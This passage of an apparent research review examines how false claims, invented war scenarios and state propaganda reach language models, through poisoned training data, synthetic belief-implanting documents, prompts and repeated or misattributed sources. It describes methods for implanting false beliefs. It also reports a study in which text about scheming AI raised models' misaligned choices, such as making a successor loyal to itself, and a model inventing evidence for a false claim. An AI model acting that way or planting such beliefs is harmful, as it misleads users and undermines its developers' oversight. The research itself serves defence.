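| 100 billion tokens (vaccine experiment) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 trillion tokens (Llama 2) | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 118,000 | 2,000 |

Neither column can safely be used to predict how much text an invented war would take. Souly and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they varied the amount of clean data directly, but they studied triggers. For a false claim, it may be more useful to compare the amount of false text with the amount of other text on the same subject. A million tokens is a tiny share of 100 billion but a much larger share of the Pile's text about vaccines.

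Popular medical benchmarks failed to identify the corrupted models, according to NYU Langone. In a simulation, the researchers caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content using a program that compared a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. That approach would be harder to apply to recent fighting, because no settled database of it exists.

### Learning the facts or learning the style

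A model can improve at answering questions about invented events without having learned the events. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) designed a test that distinguishes this kind of improvement from learning the events. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 events with made-up people and places, but no science fiction or fantasy. GPT-4o then wrote about each event in the style of news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, corporate documents and social media. It also wrote questions about the details, and the researchers kept those it could not answer without seeing the documents.

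Researchers trained several open models on a mixture of 5 per cent fiction and 95 per cent ordinary web text. In the most informative version, they trained on the documents about two-thirds of the events and withheld those about the rest. They then tested Llama 3.1 8B with four-option multiple-choice questions.

After training on the fiction, the model's accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent on events in its training text and from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent on events it had never seen. The gains were 13.4 and 12.9 percentage points, so learning the particular events can account for only about half a point. A model trained on web text alone did not improve, so the fiction caused the gain, but mostly by teaching the first model what GPT-4o's answers tend to look like.

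The model could have learned to reject some options without knowing about any of the events. One withheld question asked who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and only one of the four options was a person's name. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of all questions, and the model often chose it at first.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on structured lists of the invented facts, without the articles. These models quickly memorised the wording of the lists but improved least on the questions, and varied documents helped more. Slocum and colleagues likewise got weak results from simple rewordings. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not test whether their documents would have any effect at a realistic share of a trillion-token collection, which they put at 0.0005 per cent or less.

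The test also doesn't measure whether a model believes the events happened. A model that correctly names the discoverer of the Waterfall Whisper may have learned the contents of a story, just as a person can give Sherlock Holmes's address without thinking he lived there.

### Do related beliefs move too?

If a model learned the false claim that Estonia's government had fallen over aid to Ukraine, it might also change its answers about Estonian ministers, NATO or the next aid package. The vaccine study in *Nature Medicine* offers one sign of such spread. TechSpot reports that the study's models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the misinformation had not covered.

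*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online research post, describes a more direct test. Its author fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on synthetic documents about three egregiously false claims. These were a set of wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where a person is. For each claim, the author prepared 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, such as "School curricula in 2025 have been updated in the natural sciences" for the planet, along with their opposites.

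The author then used a linear probe to estimate how strongly the model represented each statement as true. The probe's weights are the average activations for true statements minus the average activations for false ones, w = μ(true) − μ(false). The average readings before and after training were as follows.

| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Its likely consequences | Their opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
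| Cake baking | 3B | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.34 |
| Cake baking | 8B | 0.09 to 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.38 to 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.68 to 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.26 |
| Variable mathematics | 3B | 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.37 |
| Variable mathematics | 8B | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.28 |

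The reading for the implanted claim rose every time. In the smaller model, readings for the claim's consequences rose too, but in the larger model they rose only for the mathematical claim. The changes were less selective in the smaller model, where readings for unrelated statements also changed, so part of what looked like reasoning from the claim may have been general disturbance.

These measurements are rough. The probe gave the dwarf planet a probability of 0.94 in the small model before any training on it, so a high reading there can't show that the model had learned about the discovery. Slocum and colleagues, who used a much larger model and mostly more plausible claims, also found that the model widely used implanted claims in indirect tasks. Both results could be right, because a model may use a claim when a task calls for it without changing its internal representation of every related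 sentence.

The post also reports that statements with readings near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle. This is partly arithmetic, since a reading of 0.02 can rise much further than it can fall, but unrelated statements did not show this pattern.

Training on the false claims also had a wider effect. Across 40 plainly true or false statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games", the gap between the 8B model's average readings for true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, mostly because readings for true statements fell. Training on travel-booking dialogues or helpful conversations did not change the gap, and the author concludes that false facts in particular blur the distinction. But training on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did, so any large batch of unusual text might have a similar effect.

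### Claims that arrive in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger studied false claims that reach a model through its prompt. They wanted a single model that would treat any claim in a marked field of the prompt as its own knowledge, because safety researchers otherwise have to fine-tune a new model for every false fact they want to test. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about many false claims, with each claim placed in the marked field before its document. They then put new claims in the field and counted how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as its source.

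On simple questions, the original model did this at a rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in claims added about 0.1. Adding documents about the same claims raised the rate less. In a separate test with 40 claims, it was 0.21 with one document per claim, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The model was apparently learning a general habit of accepting whatever the field contained.

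The low starting rate makes the original model look more resistant than it was. In that separate test, it went along with 30 per cent of the false claims but usually mentioned where the claim had come from, which the researchers counted as a failure. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, still usually mentioned the source after training. It came to act on about 90 per cent of the claims, but it acted without mentioning the prompt in no more than a fifth of cases.

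Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff were the exception. Slocum and colleagues had found such events easy to implant by training on documents about them, but when the claim was only in the prompt, the new method did worse than ordinary synthetic document finetuning on every evaluation. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no earlier knowledge of these events, so it attributes them to the text in front of it. This helps readers because "according to the document provided" points them to something they can check. The attribution doesn't mean that the model doubted the event, although these claims also held up less well when a user objected.

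When the trained models treated a claim as true, they sometimes made up evidence for it. When a prompt said that the interior of the East Antarctic ice sheet had thickened by 47 metres, a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B added a research consortium, a lead scientist and a precise location for the greatest increase, none of which were in the prompt. A model can thus add new false details to a fabricated event, and a person who copies its answer may pass them on.

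### Telling real things from invented ones

Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether training on one false fact changes how a model judges other invented things. They asked models whether something was "real or fictional" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word of the answer. They used 24 invented names, each paired with the name of a real thing of the same type. For example, they paired the Zarethian Accord of 1847 with the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the battle of Endermoor with the battle of Lepanto.

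Each model's score was its average probability of "real" for the real names minus its average for the invented ones. The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.938. Models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact scored 0.620 on average. They identified real things as well as before, but the probability they gave to invented things being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. They still classified most well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, as invented, giving it an average probability of 0.063 of being real.

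The names in the test had nothing to do with the 25 false facts, so the training had made the models more likely to accept unfamiliar names in general. This is worrying for questions about obscure treaties and battles, where users are least able to notice a mistake. The model trained on many claims with the marked field did better, at 0.842. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on 10,000 documents about one true but obscure fact, so it can't rule out that confident writing about any unfamiliar subject has a similar effect.

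### Speculation about AI as the nearest comparison

The studies described so far used text that presented invented claims as fact. The web also holds a great deal of open speculation about how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model trained on text about deceptive or power-seeking AI becomes more likely to act that way itself.

They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and changed only the material about AI. They tested each model by telling it that it was an AI assistant, describing a situation and offering two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers intended. They based many of the questions on published writing, including the scenario *AI 2027*. For example, a passage in which an AI designs its successor became a question about whether the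 model would make its own successor loyal to itself.

The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, at about 1 per cent of the training text, raised this to 51 per cent. The same quantity of documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. The researchers had generated no documents to match the questions from textbooks. On those questions, the rate was 40 per cent with or without the documents about misbehaving AI, and 6 per cent with the documents about well-behaved AI.

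When Tice and colleagues instead removed most text about AI from the training data, the rate on the first set of questions fell from 45 to 31 per cent. This is the best evidence in the study that existing writing on the web matters. The filter removed research, news and fiction together, so the drop can't be attributed to speculation alone. The effect of the negative documents also disappeared after the fine-tuning that makes a model an assistant. The model trained on them then chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model.

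Fiction written as stories had little effect, and much less than short, direct documents about AI behaviour. The researchers added thousands of public-domain stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI. They suggest the results were weak because most of the text was plot and setting, and because the situations were too different from those in the test. If the same holds for accounts of war, Lewis's commission report could have more influence than a conventional novel.

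The comparison with security scenarios is limited. Tice and colleagues measured what a model chooses to do when told that it is an AI, so text about AI describes the model's own role, whereas a war scenario describes governments and armies. A war scenario might change how a model expects leaders to behave in a crisis, such as how readily they escalate, without making the model claim that a particular missile was fired. The *AI 2027* questions also tested behaviour and did not ask whether the scenario's events had happened.

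None of these teams trained a model on a published war scenario and then asked the model about the scenario's events. Sutradhar and Roger's collection of false claims covers 31 subjects, including geopolitics, but a language model wrote the claims, and they lack the plot of a novel or the footnotes of a commission report.

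## Do real sources make an invented event more convincing to a model?

A reader who finds that many of the citations in Jeffrey Lewis's commission report are genuine may begin to trust the rest of the story. A forger seeks the same effect by putting a false story under a real magazine's name. Whether this works on a language model depends on when the model receives the text. In training, naming respected authorities seems to make little difference to whether a model learns a false claim. When the text is in the prompt, models favour some sources over others, but repetition easily overrides this preference. Nearly all the evidence comes from documents written for experiments, about invented people and altered figures, so it is only indirect evidence about war scenarios and propaganda.

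### Names in the training documents

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of names in an appendix to their study of implanted beliefs. They had Claude edit their synthetic documents to produce several versions. One version replaced every fictional person and institution with a well-known, credible one, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. Models trained on each version adopted the false claims about equally well. If the same holds for the invented story about Indonesia and BRICS, a report quoting the World Bank would be no more effective than one quoting an imaginary institute or nobody.

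Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests. The drop was clearest on a test that presented the model with highly technical accounts of the subject, and plainly worded documents may have prepared it poorly for that test. Slocum and colleagues also warn that this edit was less precise than swapping names, because it often made the documents more generic. The result is therefore weak evidence that an expert tone persuades a model.

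An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia, a small model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training documents stated whom an alias stood for, and each began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Other documents contained questions and answers about the person, using only the alias. These answers always agreed with the statements that had the first tag and never with those that had the second.

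In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, marked with the same two tags. This time, the training data included no questions and answers that could show which statements were right. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. Because the tags had no meaning of their own, the difference must have come from what the model learned in the first stage.

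The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. When the researchers weakened the link until a tag was right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between the tags. It remains unexplained why the model, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, did even better with statements carrying a tag it had never seen than with those carrying the reliable one.

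In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the tag was the only sign of whether a statement was useful, and attending to it helped the model predict other text. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, scattered names through ordinary prose, and nothing in the fine-tuning showed that documents naming real institutions were a better guide to anything else. Their documents also agreed with one another, so training included no conflict between sources. With 40,000 documents about a single claim, a respected name may have had little further effect. Repeating the test with about 2,000 documents, where belief was only starting to form, would show whether the number of documents is the reason.

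Ordinary pretraining probably falls between these cases. Reports from a careful newspaper agree with other text more often than posts on an anonymous forum do, so a model could learn to weigh them differently. Experiments with web addresses by Gao and colleagues suggest that models do learn something like this. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, and they propose trying real training data next.

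### When two sources disagree

A chatbot that searches the web often retrieves pages that contradict one another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families handle such contradictions. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places, organisations and events. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The model had to choose between them.

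The researchers first recorded the probability that a model gave to table A's answer when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to two different sources and measured it again. The source preference is the change:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives table A's answer a probability of 50 per cent at first, and 62 per cent once table A is attributed to a government registry and table B to a social media user. Its preference for the government source is then 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any preference the model already had for that answer. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders, since models often favour options in a particular position.

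All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

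The sources were invented too, with names such as "Melvidra News Press", so no model could have known their track records. The models were responding to the kind of source each name suggested. A forger may therefore need only a plausible name for a ministry that does not exist. The experiment can't show how much a real ministry's reputation would add.

Schuster and colleagues also added the option "Can't be answered", which was the right choice because nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement. Only a minority of the models gave it a substantial probability.

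### Repetition overrides the source

Schuster and colleagues then found that repeating a table influenced models far more than attributing it to more people. When one government table conflicted with identical tables from two social media users, every model switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 points. To test whether the models were following the majority, the researchers put both users' names above a single table. The shift fell to 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government version. When the researchers instead showed one user's table twice, the shift was 30.0 points and every model favoured the repeated version.

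People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, where hearing a statement again makes it seem more accurate. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to be influenced by repetition alone. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Their more effective remedy was further training. They taught a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to respond to a repeated table as the original model did when the table appeared only once. They also instructed it to consider the sources. Together, these steps reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in the comparison between a government source and no source.

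As a side effect, the method reduced the model's ordinary preference for the government source from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5 per cent of its original strength. It requires access to the model's weights, so someone using a commercial chatbot cannot apply it. Schuster and colleagues do not know whether it would work on realistic text, where the same story appears in different words and at different lengths. All their tests used tables and multiple-choice answers, and none allowed the model to reason in writing before answering.

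### Famous names on false reports

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used material closer to news. The researchers wrote short reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each claim was true. They usually attributed the reports to invented outlets, but in two conditions they used Reuters, the Associated Press (AP) and BBC News. The figures are the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

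| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports, one invented outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three identical reports, three invented outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical reports, attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69 | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| Three differently worded reports, three invented outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
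| Three differently worded reports, attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News | 34 | 95 | 100 | 97 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Famous agency names never raised acceptance. They made almost no difference when the reports were worded differently, and they made phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more sceptical when the reports were identical. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival agencies may have looked suspicious. In several conditions, though, acceptance was already so high that a famous name could not have raised it further. The study did not test a lone report under a famous name, which is the form a forged news story usually takes.

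Three copies from three outlets strongly swayed the two small models. Llama 3.2 responded only to the variety of outlets, since three copies from one outlet swayed it no more than a single report did. Copies affected Gemini 2.5 Pro less, but it accepted every false claim when the reports used different words. A forger can now easily reword an article, and different wording does not show that anyone gathered the information separately.

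Adding more copies sometimes reduced acceptance. With ten identical reports instead of three, acceptance fell from 71 to 44 per cent for Llama 3.2 and from 90 to 50 per cent for phi4, but it did not fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' own knowledge also limited the effect. For false claims that contradicted well-known facts, acceptance reached only 16 to 31 per cent with three copies in the three models for which Metales and colleagues give figures.

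Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note about the wire story. Three copies of one story provide only as much evidence as one report, so its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64 per cent, but it rejected everything, including true claims about invented people. The model apparently treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count the reports once. Removing the duplicates before the model sees them avoids this problem. In a simulated news stream, showing models one report from each group of copies cut the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. This did not help when the copies were reworded, because the program that grouped them looked for similar text.

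Real outlets also differ in reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take this into account, as a careful reader would. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, has 4,248 questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Haiti in 1984. The researchers asked a model for its answer, told it that a named news outlet had given a different figure, and asked again. They used 132 real outlets, each with a reliability score that earlier researchers had created by combining several sets of ratings.

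Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, an outlet's reliability had little effect on how much the models changed their answers, although a model that used this information well would change its answer more for a reliable outlet. Given two outlets of different reliability, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one 51 or 52 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, although both effects were small. Telling two of the models that the figure came from a web search did not change the result.

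Newer and larger models were better at rejecting false figures but no better at telling good outlets from bad. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92 per cent of the time when an outlet contradicted it, against 58 per cent for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet both scored 51 per cent when comparing outlets. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible claim, whereas judging an outlet requires specific knowledge it may not have learned in training.

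These results can be reconciled with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. Schuster and colleagues compared plainly different types of source, such as a civil registry and an anonymous account, and had the model choose between two documents. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news outlets with each other, and set a single claim against the model's memory. Models seem much better at recognising what type of source a name suggests than at recognising which newspapers deserve trust. A forged article in a real newspaper's name would be more convincing because it looks like news, and perhaps slightly more so if the newspaper is popular.

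### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

Fan fiction comes closest to a disclosed scenario in this group of studies, because the website's name shows that the story is invented. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a test of synthetic media literacy, includes fan fiction among the sources that a model should ignore when asked for facts. For the test, GPT-4o wrote about imaginary government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction. Each document came with a web address, such as fanfiction.net.

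They tested models that were current in mid-2025, including Llama 3, Gemma 3, GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They instructed the models in the prompt to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the first task, only an untrustworthy document had the answer to a question, so the model was supposed to say it did not know. In the second, a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. The table gives error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable one was in the style of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

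| Model | Only fan fiction has the answer | Fan fiction contradicts the encyclopedia | Detail from fan fiction enters the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

The models that reason before answering handled a direct contradiction well but did badly when the fan fiction was the only source. A model that retrieves a paragraph from a novel about an event nobody else describes is in the same position. The first column needs caution because a model that gives the figure from a story may only be reporting what the document contains, and Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models occasionally treated the whole subject as possibly fictional. The summaries are better evidence of confusion because in them the model presents the invented detail as a fact about the world.

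Models could say which sources were better when asked. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document only if another source confirmed it. No other source did, but the model's draft still mentioned grants like those in the story, and its final summary named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program" as something the agency might run.

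Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a website that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters version in 24 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 9.3 per cent for the synthetic documents. Many of these failures were refusals to answer. They think the task was harder because both articles were written as news. If so, a forgery that imitates a newspaper well would be harder to reject than an openly fictional story.

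Later work found the same gap in other settings. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate an outlet's reliability before reconsidering their answers. The ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The correlation between the models' own ratings and how far they then changed their answers was 0.46, but it would have been close to 1 if they had made full use of those ratings. Asking for ratings first did improve the models' choices between outlets, and Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend it as an easy precaution.

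Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme version in logic, mathematics and science problems. They gave twelve models a proposed answer from an outside source and tested separately whether each model could check the answer and whether it adopted it. On some logic problems, models adopted between 93 and 100 per cent of the wrong answers that they had rejected when asked only to check them. None of these problems involved news, but the result suggests that even when a model can identify a bad source, a user can't assume that the source didn't affect its answer.

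### What twenty reports are worth

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a set of reports ought to change anyone's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that an event happened divided by the probability that it did not:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the event happened ÷ chance of the report if it did not)

Suppose the odds of a border skirmish are 1 to 1,000 before any report appears. A report from a mediocre source is twice as likely to appear if the skirmish happened as if it did not, so each independent report doubles the odds. Twenty such reports multiply them by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The odds become about 1,049 to 1, and the probability of the skirmish rises from 0.1 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

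If nineteen of the reports are copies of the first, they add no evidence, because once the first appeared they would have followed whether or not the skirmish took place. The odds double only once, to 1 to 500, which is a probability of 0.2 per cent. The same twenty web pages therefore justify either near-certainty or continued disbelief, depending on where the writers got the story.

Many real cases fall between these two, as when several journalists do some work of their own but depend on the same official. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this. If the errors in k reports follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the reports are worth

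k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Applying it to twenty reports that all tell the same story gives the following results.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Equivalent number of independent reports | Odds that the skirmish happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20 | 1,049 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1 to 126 | 0.8% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |

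Even a slight dependence between reports removes most of the apparent certainty. With a correlation of 0.3, any number of reports can provide no more evidence than 3.3 independent ones. A network of websites would therefore gain very little by publishing the story another thousand times, if the reader knew how the reports were related.

Copying is common in honest journalism too. In a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. In the pairs they labelled, both outlets had usually run the same agency story or had the same owner. Copying is therefore not always a sign of manipulation, but a model should not count copies as confirmation.

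Telling a model to count each source only once gives the right answer when reports from the same source are copies, but the wrong one when they add information. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on models from late 2026, using artificial problems in which they could calculate the correct probability. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and each report was right 65 per cent of the time. When the three reports from a source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they ignored useful evidence. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in that case, but it did better when the reports were copies.

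A model may also give too little weight to its prior view. In arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models gave that view only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires once they were given an outside answer. If a model treated the skirmish the same way, with a weight of 0.4, its initial odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 1 to 16 before the content of the report had any effect. Four doublings would then bring it to even odds, while a Bayesian reader would need ten. Nobody has measured this weight for news events, but a low weight might explain why a single report convinced Gemini 2.5 Flash of most false claims. The models in the arithmetic test also gave their own view less weight when the outside answer came from a software tool than when it came from a user, and search results usually reach a chatbot through a tool.

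### What a genuine citation adds

Lewis's novel cites, for example, American investigators' work on the Airbus A320 power fault. That work would exist whether or not North Korea had shot down an airliner in March 2020, so by the same rule, citing it multiplies the odds of the shootdown by about 1. The citation does make one step in the story easier to believe, because it shows that such an aircraft can lose power. Two hundred more citations of this kind would add background detail but barely change the odds of the shootdown. A document that could exist only if the shootdown had happened, such as an investigator's report on the wreckage, would change the odds a great deal, but an invented event cannot have a genuine one.

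A model may judge an invented event partly by the accuracy of the details around it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the forecasting records of two people in an imaginary village. One had predicted the river's level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Each then endorsed an explanation for some other local event, for example that goat pens had caused a fever. Five of the models gave such natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence, on a scale of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed them, although predicting a river requires no knowledge of disease. The better record added at most 6 points to explanations involving spirits. An invented missile strike involves nothing supernatural, so a model might similarly treat a document's many accurate details as a good record and give the strike more credence.

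None of these studies tested that possibility. Slocum and colleagues put the names of real authorities into false documents, and Metales and colleagues put the names of real news agencies on reports that those agencies never published. Both are false attributions, as in forged news. Lewis instead cited real documents accurately but placed them beside an event that they do not mention. To measure the effect, researchers would have to write three versions of one invented event that differ only in whether the citations are genuine, invented or absent, and then ask a model about the event itself. They would need to test this both in training and in the prompt, since the two have given different results so far. They should also let the model search the web, because confirming that the genuine citations are correct might make it more confident in the event.

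## Is such material in the data that models are trained on?

In the training experiments described so far, researchers put the false text into the training data themselves. Propaganda and war fiction may also get there from the web, but this is harder to check because the companies behind the leading chatbots keep their training data secret. Outsiders can search open collections built from similar web pages, or give a finished model the start of a known text and see whether it reproduces the rest. Both methods have found state propaganda, but nobody seems to have used either to look for war scenarios.

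*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies, including the comparison of Chinese and English answers that NPR described. Five of the six concern China. The researchers started with what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the Chinese state wrote or selected. Their sample contained about 530,000 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They chose the articles by origin and did not sort them by whether they were true.

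### State wording in an open collection

The first study searched CulturaX, an open collection derived from Common Crawl, which includes about 190 million documents in Chinese. A program counted the sequences of five consecutive words in each document and compared them with those in the state's articles. If a and b are the lists of counts for two documents, then

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

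which is 0 when the documents share no sequence and 1 when their counts are identical. Two documents with 100 different sequences each, 20 of them shared, would score 0.2. The researchers used that score as the threshold for a match, after two assistants had read sample pairs. Of the pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged 86 per cent to involve copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged 95 per cent.

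This rule matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent. The rate was much higher on political subjects, from about 3 to 24 per cent of the pages that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. It was highest for pages about plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pages about football and the weather were matched at close to the average rate.

When the researchers searched for the text of Chinese Wikipedia articles in the same way as the state's articles, they found state wording in about 12 times as many documents. This is a fairer comparison than the paper's figure of about 41 times, which the researchers repeat in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. That figure compares the 1.64 per cent of documents with state wording, found anywhere on the web, with the share hosted on Chinese Wikipedia's own site.

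Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's, a machinery manufacturer's and one for reading novels. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article. Waight and colleagues think official phrasing has spread across the Chinese internet, often without a direct order to reprint it. A developer who blocked government sites would therefore keep most of this text. The study shows that the state's wording is common in an open collection, but can't show which companies trained on it.

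Such material also comes from countries other than China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracts 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, another open collection of web text. In several languages with little text online, state media make up a substantial share of all web data, reaching 17.8 per cent in Uyghur. Among state media pages in English, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Because this study identifies articles by outlet, it would miss the kind of copying that accounts for most of the Chinese matches.

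### Phrases that commercial models complete

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on such text. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending nearly matched the real one. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as many as they completed from a set of common phrases on other Chinese web pages.

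One memorised phrase is a slogan about strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". It appears on so many pages that a model could learn it without seeing a state newspaper. The researchers therefore also tested random three-sentence passages from widely reprinted articles, and models could reproduce some of those too. The models very likely trained on state-coordinated articles, but the percentages don't measure how many, because models can recite only a small part of what they have seen. An estimate cited in the paper puts it at about 1 per cent for one older model.

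The researchers have since repeated the test on models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test, since the newer models could write longer answers and were told to continue the text without comment. The researchers also rescored both old and new models, counting a match anywhere in the answer, so the new rates aren't directly comparable with the paper's 3 to 10 per cent. Models still complete state phrases more often than ordinary ones, and that comparison is safer because both kinds of phrase went through the same procedure.

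### Further training on scripted news

Finding text in a model's training data doesn't show that the text changed the model's answers. In the third study, Waight and colleagues therefore trained three versions of Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese. They trained one on scripted news articles, one on other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and one on general Chinese web pages. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers about China with those of the original model.

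After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50 per cent would have meant no change. Training on other state-controlled news and ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so, which suggests that part of the shift comes from Chinese-language text in general. The larger effect of the scripted articles is the best evidence that the state's own wording matters.

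For example, when the researchers asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, as did the one trained on 64,000 general web pages. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country". Training on the scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the articles' simplified Chinese.

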